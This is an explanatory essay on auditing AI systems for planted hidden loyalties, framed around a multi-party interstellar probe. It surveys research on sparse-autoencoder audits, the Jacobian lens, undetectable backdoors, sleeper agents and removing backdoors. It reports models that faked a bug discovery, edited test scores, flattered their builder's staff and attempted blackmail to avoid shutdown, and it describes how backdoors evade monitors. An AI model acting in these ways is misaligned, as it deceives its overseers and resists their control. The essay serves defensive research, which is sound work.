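*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which features led to the right answer. The test model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation, but it rarely admitted this. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told only that the model had some hidden behaviour.

Software asked the model 50 general questions, recorded the activations at layer 50 and listed the 50 strongest features at each word. Another AI discarded features that concerned only grammar, then skipped any word whose remaining features had no common theme. The features left after this filtering concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy until it found that the model opposed regulation only when the subject was AI.

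The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 attempts without the list of features and in eight of 16 with it. It used the features to form a guess, which it then had to confirm through ordinary conversation. In a probe AI, a feature for one party's shipyards might become active whenever the model reads about an unclaimed moon. Inspectors would then write swap tests about shipyards and moons.

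### An auditing game with four human teams

An earlier blind audit used human teams. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in AI training have certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model tried to satisfy these biases and hid this from users. Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model.

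The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the concealed objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data, where all three found important clues.

Since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game can't show which mattered more. With only four teams, luck may also have affected the result. The result is still a good reason for the parties to a probe to insist on access to both. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access again wasn't enough in a similar game about models that deliberately underperform.

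A human team can audit a given model only once, because afterwards its members know the model's hidden objective. Bricken and colleagues (2025) instead used AI agents to audit the same model. The agents can start from scratch as often as researchers like.

### What helped the auditor in AuditBench

AuditBench extends the game to 56 test models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Four models share each behaviour but were trained differently. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

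| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many samples of the model continuing a plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing a user's message | No | 53.2% |
| Many samples of the model finishing an answer that the auditor began | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

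For the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent read all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same tools gave it no advantage over ordinary conversation.

The five white-box tools, which read or changed the activations, had mixed effects. In the group of models that was easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference in another group, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points in the remaining two. The groups are equally large, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

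Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap", meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the agent's conclusions. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool; it never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The agent could also fail to see what a good clue meant. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by copying the expected answers into its code. When the sparse autoencoder produced a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

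Better auditors should close some of this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens. Experienced researchers with several years to study one model could probably learn more with the same tools.

One result is still worrying for a shared probe. A test model gave researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally, which is perhaps the closest of the 14 behaviours to favouring a builder's own people. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Asking the model to write users' messages worked much better, because the model kept inventing users who said they were from Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

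Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their test models may be easier to audit than real cases. They added each behaviour to a finished model with a small amount of further training, which tends to change a small, readable part of a model's activity. They tried to make the audits harder by training the models not to confess and by varying the training. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, so a method that works on one kind of test model may do badly on another.

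Inspectors who have repeated the training of a probe's AI would also have copies of the model from before and after every stage, which this agent lacked. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after further training. It inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

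### Reading the words a model might say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a tool that describes activations in words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the *Jacobian lens*. If someone slightly increases one number in an activation, some words become more likely to appear later in the model's output and others less likely. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these effects for every number at every layer and averaged them over 1,000 texts. This gives a large table *J* for each layer. The model already has a table *W* that turns its final activation into scores for words. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens combines the two tables with an activation *h*:

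scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

The highest-scoring words are those that this activation generally makes the model more likely to say. They often name something that is in neither the text nor the answer. Unlike a linear classifier, the lens doesn't need labelled examples of what the inspectors want to find.

Several of the examples come from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model had to find a bug in the core of an operating system. It failed, so it inserted a bug and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another, the model edited a file of test scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on, and the words the lens showed included "manipulation".

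Another example had already appeared in the *system card* for Claude Opus 4.5, the document in which the developer describes a new model and its test results. The model had received false search results and ignored them without comment. At that point in the text the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection", so the model had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it. In all these cases, as in Anthropic's search for test awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2, the developer examined its own model. The parties to a probe would have to do this work themselves, on weights whose hash they had checked.

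Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. Just as the model began to answer, "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 highest-scoring words, even after a question such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. This is impressive, but the researchers knew which two words to count. Most of the other words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an inspector who didn't know the objective could easily have overlooked the two that mattered. Comparing the highest-scoring words before and after each stage of training would make new ones easier to notice.

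Another test model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When someone asked the model for ordinary code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", but it showed no sign of a problem on questions unrelated to code. If a probe's hidden loyalty concerns only disputes over moons, inspectors may have to ask about moons before the lens shows any sign of it.

The lens also misses much of the model's activity. It can name only concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and many parties' names will be longer than that. The researchers' extension to longer phrases still needs work. Most of the model's features lie outside the part that the lens reads. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares that part to the thoughts that people can describe and use in deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. Gurnee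 and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the part that the lens reads.

The lens may therefore be better at finding broad loyalties than narrow ones. An AI with a broad loyalty has to work out what would help its principal in each new situation, the kind of flexible reasoning the lens seems to capture. A narrow loyalty, such as always favouring the same side in one kind of dispute, might not require such reasoning.

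Gurnee and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could use the lens to judge 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal activity in six transcripts. The agent did about as well as one using *natural-language autoencoders*, a more resource-intensive tool that describes activations in sentences, in four of the transcripts and clearly worse in the other two. In one of these two, a user wrote in English and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoders' descriptions indicated that the model had identified the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka" gave the first cultural hint, but the lens showed nothing Russian that early.

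The comparison is rough, because the expensive tool also supplied the answers treated as correct, and its output can be false. But a probe AI might recognise the builder's people from equally faint clues, so inspectors shouldn't assume it hasn't recognised them just because the lens doesn't show it.

### Does the model favour a party or just know more about it?

If the training data include far more documents from A's country than from B's, the model may have more features for A's ships, laws and politicians, and a linear classifier may recognise A more reliably. These differences don't show that the model favours A. Kwon and colleagues think inspectors should ask whether A plays a special role in guiding the model's actions, compared with similar actors.

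Inspectors can investigate this by suppressing A's direction. Let *d* be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let *a* be its strength in an activation *h*. Inspectors find *a* by multiplying *h* and *d* number by number and adding up, as in the earlier example. They then replace *h* with

*h* − *a* × *d*

and let the model continue. Suppose they try this on 200 disputes that A narrowly won, and 40 rulings change. They then suppress B's direction in 200 similar disputes that B narrowly won, and only six change. A's identity apparently influenced the rulings much more than B's did. The inspectors should also remove random directions of similar strength, because any interference with a model may change some of its rulings.

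Exchanging the two parties tests neutrality more directly. If *d*_A and *d*_B are the directions for A and B, at right angles to each other, and *a* and *b* are their strengths, the inspectors replace *h* with

*h* + (*b* − *a*) × *d*_A + (*a* − *b*) × *d*_B.

If A had a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, A now has 1 and B has 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. If the model is neutral, B should now receive what A received before.

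Gurnee and colleagues exchanged concepts in a similar way and could often redirect the model's answers. When an exchange failed, the original concept usually hadn't been very active. Inspectors of a probe could exchange the model's own representation of who is involved, so they wouldn't need to disguise every ship, engine and language that might identify a party. They would have to check that the exchange worked, for instance by asking the model who filed the claim. If it still names A, it must also store A's identity somewhere else, and the ruling is no evidence either way.

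Inspectors could also use suppression to make their tests more convincing to the model. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation", the model remarked on being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Inspectors could repeat their swap tests with the same directions suppressed to see whether favouritism appears.

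Another experiment suggests a test for rulings that go against the model's preferences. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no generally accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the outcome it had rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that outcome. But the lens showed "BUT" in capitals right after the forced choice, much more strongly than when they forced the outcome it preferred. A probe's inspectors could force rulings against each party in turn. If the internal "BUT" is strongest when A loses, they should examine more closely how the model treats A.

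### Tests on models with a planted loyalty

No peer-reviewed study appears to be devoted to white-box detection of planted loyalties. *LoyalLens*, a small research-sprint project by 2vane, compared models loyal to a fictional principal with control models whose training data were identical except for about 120 tokens in the answers. A linear classifier separated the loyal model from its control perfectly, even on prompts that didn't mention the principal. This worked in two families of small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion weights. However, a direction found for one principal did not work for another.

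Critics could object that any two models with different training are likely to differ somewhere. 2vane replies that only the 120 tokens differ, so the loyalty must be what separates the models. That is reasonable for the experiment, but the inspectors of a probe will have no honest twin to compare with its model. To train one, they would have to know which examples to replace. Two models might also separate perfectly if the 120 tokens were about a favourite colour, so perfect separation doesn't show that a difference is dangerous.

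2vane also tested whether the loyal models treated the principal's interests as a reason to act. Leaving out one term, the test fits this line to a set of decisions:

*y* = *α* + *β* × *m*

Here *m* is how much the principal has at stake, and *y* is how strongly the model leans towards the principal. A high *α* means the model favours the principal regardless of the stakes, and a high *β* means it favours the principal more as the stakes rise. The test models favoured the principal, but not more strongly when it had more at stake. Either pattern would violate a probe's neutrality, but a high *β* would probably be worse, because the AI would help the builder most when the builder had the most at stake.

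*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a hackathon that Apart Research held on 24–26 July 2026. For that event, xero91 released ten small test models in *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*. The models have five kinds of principal, so researchers can test whether a classifier trained on some kinds also works on others. If it doesn't, inspectors will need a separate classifier for every plausible principal, and they may not have examples of loyalty to each.

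### When the builder knows the methods

A builder who has planted a loyalty can read the same research as the inspectors and prepare for their tools. Evidence on how well white-box methods detect concealed objectives is mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) mentions an experiment in which linear classifiers failed on a model with a hidden goal, then reports classifiers that were highly effective in the same setting. It also introduces a classifier design that uses many layers and words together. A classifier may therefore fail only because the inspectors chose a poor design, but they won't know this unless they can test it on a model with a known loyalty.

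Comparisons between white-box tools and black-box monitors have also given mixed results. *Telling FIBS* cites studies in which linear classifiers did at least as well as the monitors at predicting unsafe answers and at detecting models that lied in response to dangerous requests. Its main example of white-box tools failing to help is AuditBench.

Competitions may show more clearly how well lie detectors for AI models work. EleutherAI, an AI research group, entered a month-long contest in July 2026 in which 19 teams built such detectors. The organisers ranked black-box and white-box methods separately and kept some test data secret for the final ranking, so that teams couldn't tune their detectors to it. Even a good lie detector might miss a probe AI that is secretly loyal to its builder, because the AI wouldn't have to lie if it read every unclear clause in the builder's favour.

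The parties can fix the order of the work to make it harder for a builder to prepare for their tests. The builder first publishes the hash of the final weights. Each party then privately chooses its classifiers, the layers those classifiers read, and the words it will look for with the lens. The builder can still prepare for well-known methods, but can't adjust the weights to defeat a particular party's test.

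If a test finds something suspicious, the builder shouldn't keep training the same model until it passes, because the training might hide a loyalty without removing it. The parties should find out which stage of training introduced the problem, return to a checkpoint from before that stage, and train again on data that they have all approved. They would then need new tests, since the builder has seen the old ones.

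## Why the absence of a hidden loyalty cannot be fully proved

Even if a probe AI passes every inspection, the parties have no proof that it lacks a hidden loyalty. This is true even when the builds match, all ten parties get the same weights when they repeat the training, and neither the swap tests nor the white-box tools show any favouritism. Better tools would help, but three obstacles that people often confuse would remain. No checker can judge every possible program correctly, some planted behaviour is too hard for any practical test to find, and the parties may be unable to write down everything they want to forbid.

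### What Rice's theorem rules out

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide whether a program has a given behavioural property, such as being free of hidden loyalties, if some programs have that property and others don't.

A perfect neutrality checker cannot exist, because it could be used to tell, for every program, whether that program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do this. For any program *P*, one could write a second program that runs *P* and, if *P* ever finishes, awards every asteroid to A. If *P* runs for ever, the second program never makes a ruling and so never favours anyone. The second program is therefore neutral exactly when *P* runs for ever, so checking its neutrality would reveal whether *P* stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a similar argument against a verifier that could judge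 whether any AI model is aligned with people's values.

Rice's theorem concerns a single procedure that has to handle every program, including those written to defeat it. Somebody may still be able to prove a particular program neutral, as with the ten lines that divide fuel at the depot. The parties can ask the builder for a program that comes with a proof and refuse everything else. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can decide any such property of a sufficiently general AI, which goes too far if it means one particular AI. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that the limits on verification don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

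Under this policy, the parties would reject some safe AIs. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that an AI could likewise be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Rejecting such an AI wastes the work that went into it but doesn't put anyone in danger.

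Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a neural network that makes one ruling, because the network does a fixed number of calculations on a text of limited length. In principle, inspectors could try every text, so for a trained model the amount of computation is a bigger problem than logic. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

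*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can be planted in a model so that no efficient test can find them.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore studied an easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). Their defender sees one input and has to say whether the model is misbehaving on it, without having to search the whole model in advance. On a probe, a monitor could do this for each dispute before the AI's ruling takes effect.

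They describe the task as a game in which every function must come from an agreed class and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether A wins a dispute.

1. The attacker picks an honest function *f* and decides how often each kind of input occurs.
2. Chance picks one of these inputs, *t*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks an altered function *g*. It has to disagree with *f* on *t*, but may disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of all inputs.
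4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a random input or *g* with *t*. The defender can examine the whole function and has to say which pair it is.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is defendable if some strategy wins almost every time.

The attacker in the game can't choose the trigger. If they could, they could pick two functions, either of which might be the original, and the defender would have no way to tell which one was. A real builder would choose the activation condition, such as a dispute over one particular moon, so the game is easier for the defender than a real mission would be. If the defender can't win the game, we can't count on a probe's monitor to succeed either, but a defence that works in the game might still fail on a real mission.

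With unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class is. Its *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. For example, the rule "a shipyard is a threat if it weighs more than *w* tonnes" has a VC dimension of 1, because changing *w* can give either answer for one shipyard but can never make the lighter of two shipyards a threat and the heavier one safe. A class that can fit any combination of rulings on a million disputes has a VC dimension of at least a million.

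The defender can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. Suppose the class has a VC dimension of 1,000 and the attacker changed one answer in a million. The defender collects the function's answers to 200,000 random inputs, which have only an 18% chance of including a changed one, and uses them to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this a few thousand times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's actual answer. This method is wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

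This reverses the pattern in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, where auditors missed a narrow loyalty because their questions didn't trigger it. In the game, a narrow change that takes effect is the easiest kind to catch, because nearly all the other answers are honest and show what the changed answer should have been. A broad loyalty would affect too many answers for the vote to work.

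The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large model the guarantee covers only extremely rare changes. The best prediction method can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked which classes have a defence that runs in a reasonable time.

| Class of functions | Is there a fast defence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that a computer can learn quickly from examples | Yes | The defender can learn replacements and take a vote |
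| Decision trees of limited size, if all inputs are equally likely | Yes, as fast as running the tree once | The defender can count the questions behind an answer |
| Logical circuits of limited size, which can represent any reasonably fast program | No, under cryptographic assumptions | Some circuits are too hard to analyse |
| Shallow circuits of limited size | Unknown | They are probably too hard to learn, but another defence may exist |

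A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each test halves the share of inputs that continue along a given branch. In a tree with 1,000 end points, an ordinary input has less than a 0.1% chance of going through 20 or more tests. A change that affects very few inputs must come after a long series of tests, so the defender can detect it just by counting them.

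Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the function reached its answer, much as a white-box audit does. They hope to find similar defences for more complicated functions, but they also give a discouraging example, a short logical formula that differs from an honest one on a single input. Every part of it regularly receives every combination of signals, so inspectors looking for a part that is almost never active would find nothing unless they first rewrote the formula.

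The defender in this game sees only the finished function. Christiano and colleagues give an example of a class of functions that has no fast defence, but they note that the defender would win easily if it had one piece of information from the function's construction. They would like researchers to study games in which the defender knows more about how the function was made. Parties that have repeated a probe AI's training would know a lot about how it was made.

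*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result about behaviour that enters a model only through the labels of its training examples, which are the answers it learns to give. If a model can learn an activation condition from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and reconstruct the condition. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no condition that worked for the attacker and that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

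The defender needs examples known to meet the condition, and inspectors usually have none. The parties to a probe would have the builder's examples somewhere in the training data, but would have to find them among millions of others. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a builder who influences the random numbers used in training or edits the weights directly. The parties can prevent both by jointly drawing the random seed and repeating the training exactly.

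### Removing a planted behaviour without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a planted behaviour that no test can detect, much as people can wash germs off their hands without knowing whether there are any.

The idea comes from methods for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts but keeps only the last two digits, and its answers are wrong for 15% of questions, scattered at random, including 37 + 45. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 20, and asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20. The user then asks for the sum of the two results, 57 + 25, and gets 82. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

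A builder wouldn't place errors at random, so the method for AI models has to be more careful. Suppose a model estimates an asteroid's value from *n* measurements, and the true value is a nearly linear function of them. The builder has made the model overvalue one asteroid. The defender draws a line through that asteroid's measurements and picks two other points on the line, each of which, taken alone, is as random as a typical asteroid. The model is accurate for most asteroids, so it is probably accurate at both points. Suppose the points lie 2 and 5 units away on the same side, and the model values them at 24 and 30. The value rises by 2 per unit, so the asteroid should be worth about 20, even if the model's direct estimate is higher. The defender repeats this along other lines and takes the median of the results.

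Small errors grow when the defender extends the line back to the asteroid. With the basic method, they are guaranteed to grow by a factor of at most 20*n*, where *n* is the number of measurements, so with 100 measurements an error of 1 could become 2,000. The builder can also control where in that range the answer falls, which would be enough to tilt every close valuation. An improved method slows the growth and stops the builder from shifting the average result, provided nobody has manipulated the noise in the true values. If the true value follows a curve, errors grow much faster. For a cubic function of 100 measurements, the factor is around 700 million, leaving out a constant. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a defender cannot avoid such growth when recovering the true value only by questioning the model.

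The defender can produce a complete clean model if the inputs are yes-or-no facts and the right answers depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from trusted data. A sufficiently accurate model must contain all these patterns, so the builder has almost no influence on the clean model.

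All these methods require that the right answers have a simple form and that the defender know how often different inputs occur. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without such restrictions, cleaning a model by questioning it is generally no easier than training a new one. Disputes at another star meet neither requirement, because nobody knows which ones will arise, and the right reading of an unclear clause does not take a simple form such as a linear function. The methods might suit a numerical task such as estimating the ore in a moon from instrument readings, where the parties would otherwise struggle to notice a slanted result. They wouldn't help if someone had tampered with the instruments.

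Researchers are looking for more functions that can be corrected like this. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) describes a system that searches for correction methods automatically and found one for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function used in many neural networks. But a network that computes its sigmoids perfectly can still have a hidden loyalty in its weights.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare a fixed model with a defender who can do more computation after seeing the input. They construct tasks with many valid answers on which this defender withstands attacks that would defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. Their attackers send misleading inputs and don't plant anything in the model, so the result applies more directly to colonists who try to fool the AI than to hidden loyalties. Still, it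 is a reason to give a probe spare computing power for checks at the star.

### Why the list of forbidden loyalties may never be complete

These defences assume there is a right answer, or an honest function to compare the model with. For a hidden loyalty, it can be hard to say what the honest function would be.

A list of forbidden actions would miss too much, because a broad loyalty can lead to actions that nobody planned. The parties could instead list forbidden loyalties, including loyalty to any of the parties or to plausible outsiders. They would also have to list causes and beliefs, because a test that swaps one name for another doesn't expose a loyalty to a doctrine.

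Inspectors would then have to consider the AI's style of judgement. Some judges read a contract literally, while others ask what its authors meant. Neither approach is disloyal, and the AI has to read contracts somehow. But if the builder's lawyers draft most of the contracts at a star, a literal reading will usually favor the builder.

The AI could also be loyal to a party that doesn't exist yet, such as whichever settlement inherits the builder's archive in 400 years, or a successor AI that the builder plans to send later. No list of names written before launch would include such a party.

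Suppose inspectors identify 30 traits that a settlement may or may not have, such as a certain language or type of engine. These traits can be combined in more than a billion ways, and an AI that prefers any one combination might one day favor only the builder's people. Nearly all such preferences are harmless, but inspectors can't tell from the weights which ones are harmful, because that depends on who has those traits centuries from now.

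An inspector can't tell from the weights whether a builder intended the AI to favour one party, because another builder could produce the same weights by accident. The parties could ignore intentions and forbid all favouritism, but they would then need a definition of fair treatment that covers every case.

The probe's builders could write down what the AI should do and forbid everything else. This works for a well-defined task such as dividing fuel, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that for open-ended judgement, preference data and written principles only shift the problem to the specification.

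Courts can work without a complete list of judges' biases because the losing side can appeal and lawmakers can correct a series of bad rulings. If nobody at the destination star can overrule a probe's AI, neither remedy is available, at least until help arrives.

### Using simpler models

The parties could choose a type of model that is less able to hold a hidden loyalty, because a model that can't memorise exceptions has no way to store a special rule for one moon. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) finds that, in its mathematical framework, a learning problem's vulnerability to planted behaviour depends on how much the problem allows a model to memorise.

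A simple model, such as a decision tree with 1,000 end points, could rank claims by filing date, distance and share of the costs. Each party could read the whole tree, so it wouldn't matter much who had changed it last. But a tree can't read a 300-page claim, detect a forged survey or negotiate with colonists. If a language model first turns the claim into numbers for the tree, the language model could have a hidden loyalty, and whoever trained it last would still have an advantage. Simple models are therefore most useful where the numbers come from signed forms or independent instruments.

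### Retraining by one party after another

The ten parties could also take turns training the finished model further, each hoping to overwrite anything the earlier ones had planted. But no one would train it after the tenth party, so anything that party planted could remain. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that, in their game, a defence that works when the model is used is like letting the defender change the model after the attacker, which is enough if the attacker gets only one chance to change it.

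Later training may not remove much of a hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behaviour could survive standard safety training and was most persistent in their largest models. Each round of training could also weaken skills it doesn't cover. If every round reduced the model's performance by 2%, ten rounds would reduce it by about 18%. The parties would also have to audit the new weights.

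The parties could draw lots for the last turn after everyone has published a hash of their training data, but a dishonest party would then have a one in ten chance of going last, which is far too high. It would be better to end with a round that no single party controls, using data they have all approved and a seed they have drawn together. Everyone could repeat this round and check the result. But it would have to be extensive enough to erase whatever the earlier rounds had trained into the model, and at some point the parties might as well train a new one.

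Goldwasser and colleagues' method for removing planted behaviour also raises the question of who acts last. It replaces the suspect model with a "canonical" one, and the defender decides what counts as canonical. This works for a customer who distrusts a supplier, but among ten rivals, whoever decides takes over the builder's privileged position, so the rivals have to decide together.

The parties can avoid taking turns by training ten separate models and having the probe follow the majority. A single disloyal model would then matter only in close votes. This takes about ten times as much computing, and it doesn't work well for advice or designs, which are hard to vote on. It also fails if enough parties collude or if the models share contaminated data.

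### Giving the AI less power

The parties could accept that they can't rule out a hidden loyalty and limit what it could achieve, for example by having a verified gate block certain actions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on attacks that mislead AI agents by manipulating a request's context. They argue that fixed policies either let such attacks through or block legitimate requests.

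A probe with fixed rules would have a similar problem. If it may not fire on a ship without a signed order from Earth, its AI can't attack the builder's rivals on its own initiative. But at a star ten light-years away, getting that order would take twenty years, and an invader could do as it liked in the meantime. An AI that may only protect its mandate and stop unauthorised launches also couldn't enforce Forethought's ban on astronomical suffering, because it wouldn't be allowed to inspect the colony's computers.

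Any power the AI gives up goes to someone else. If it can't settle claims, the first people to arrive will probably settle them, which favours the party with the fastest ships. If the limits can change after launch, whoever can sign the change has the final say over them. The parties could require all ten signatures, but then one party's refusal or lost key could block a correction that the other nine urgently need.

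## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to launch

After the inspections, the ten parties have to decide whether to launch. Even if they found nothing suspicious, the AI could still have a hidden loyalty, so they need a rough estimate of the remaining risk and a rule for deciding whether to accept it.

### What three clean results are worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a probe. Before the inspection, there is a 5% chance that the AI has a hidden loyalty. The parties run three checks: a search of the training data, a large set of swap tests, and an audit of the model's internal activity. Each check catches a hidden loyalty 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm.

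In 100,000 such missions, 5,000 would have a disloyal AI. If the checks are independent, each one misses a fifth of the disloyal AIs that reach it, leaving 1,000 after the first check, 200 after the second and 40 after the third. All 95,000 loyal AIs also pass, so 40 of the 95,040 AIs with three clean results are disloyal, or about 0.04%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a loyalty falls into a blind spot that all three checks share. Of the 5,000 disloyal AIs, 500 pass for this reason. The checks catch all but 36 of the other 4,500. So 536 of the 95,536 AIs that pass are disloyal, or about 0.56%, which is 13 times the earlier figure.

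Adding more checks with the same blind spot hardly reduces the risk. Even a hundred of them would miss the 500 in the blind spot and leave a risk of 0.52%. Adding one different check that catches half of the remaining loyalties, including half of those in the blind spot, would cut the risk to 0.28%.

The parties probably won't agree on the 5% either, since it depends on how far each of them trusts the builder.

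| Chance of a hidden loyalty before the checks | After three clean results, if independent | After three clean results, with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.008% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

The parties may find it easier to agree on how strong the evidence is. With independent checks, a sound AI is 125 times as likely as a disloyal one to pass all three. With the blind spot, it is only about nine times as likely. Each party can then apply the agreed factor to its own starting figure.

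For a narrow loyalty, a detection rate of 80% is optimistic. Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing in their test models until they were told who the principal was. If each check caught only 30% of loyalties, three clean results would leave a risk of 1.8%, even with independent checks.

### Why separate efforts fail together

Nobody knows how often different checks on an AI miss the same problem, but software engineers have studied a similar question for forty years. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. This works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program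 that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

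About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Several others handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so having different teachers didn't prevent students from making the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson didn't think the instructions caused the faults, and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

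Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed it.

The finding has held up so far with AI programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original instructions to AI agents built on models from several companies. Forty-eight programs passed the entrance test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. The agents made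 this mistake in all three programming languages they used.

Majority voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times. The worst program failed 10,469 times, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made and left the shared ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model wrote the whole group. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

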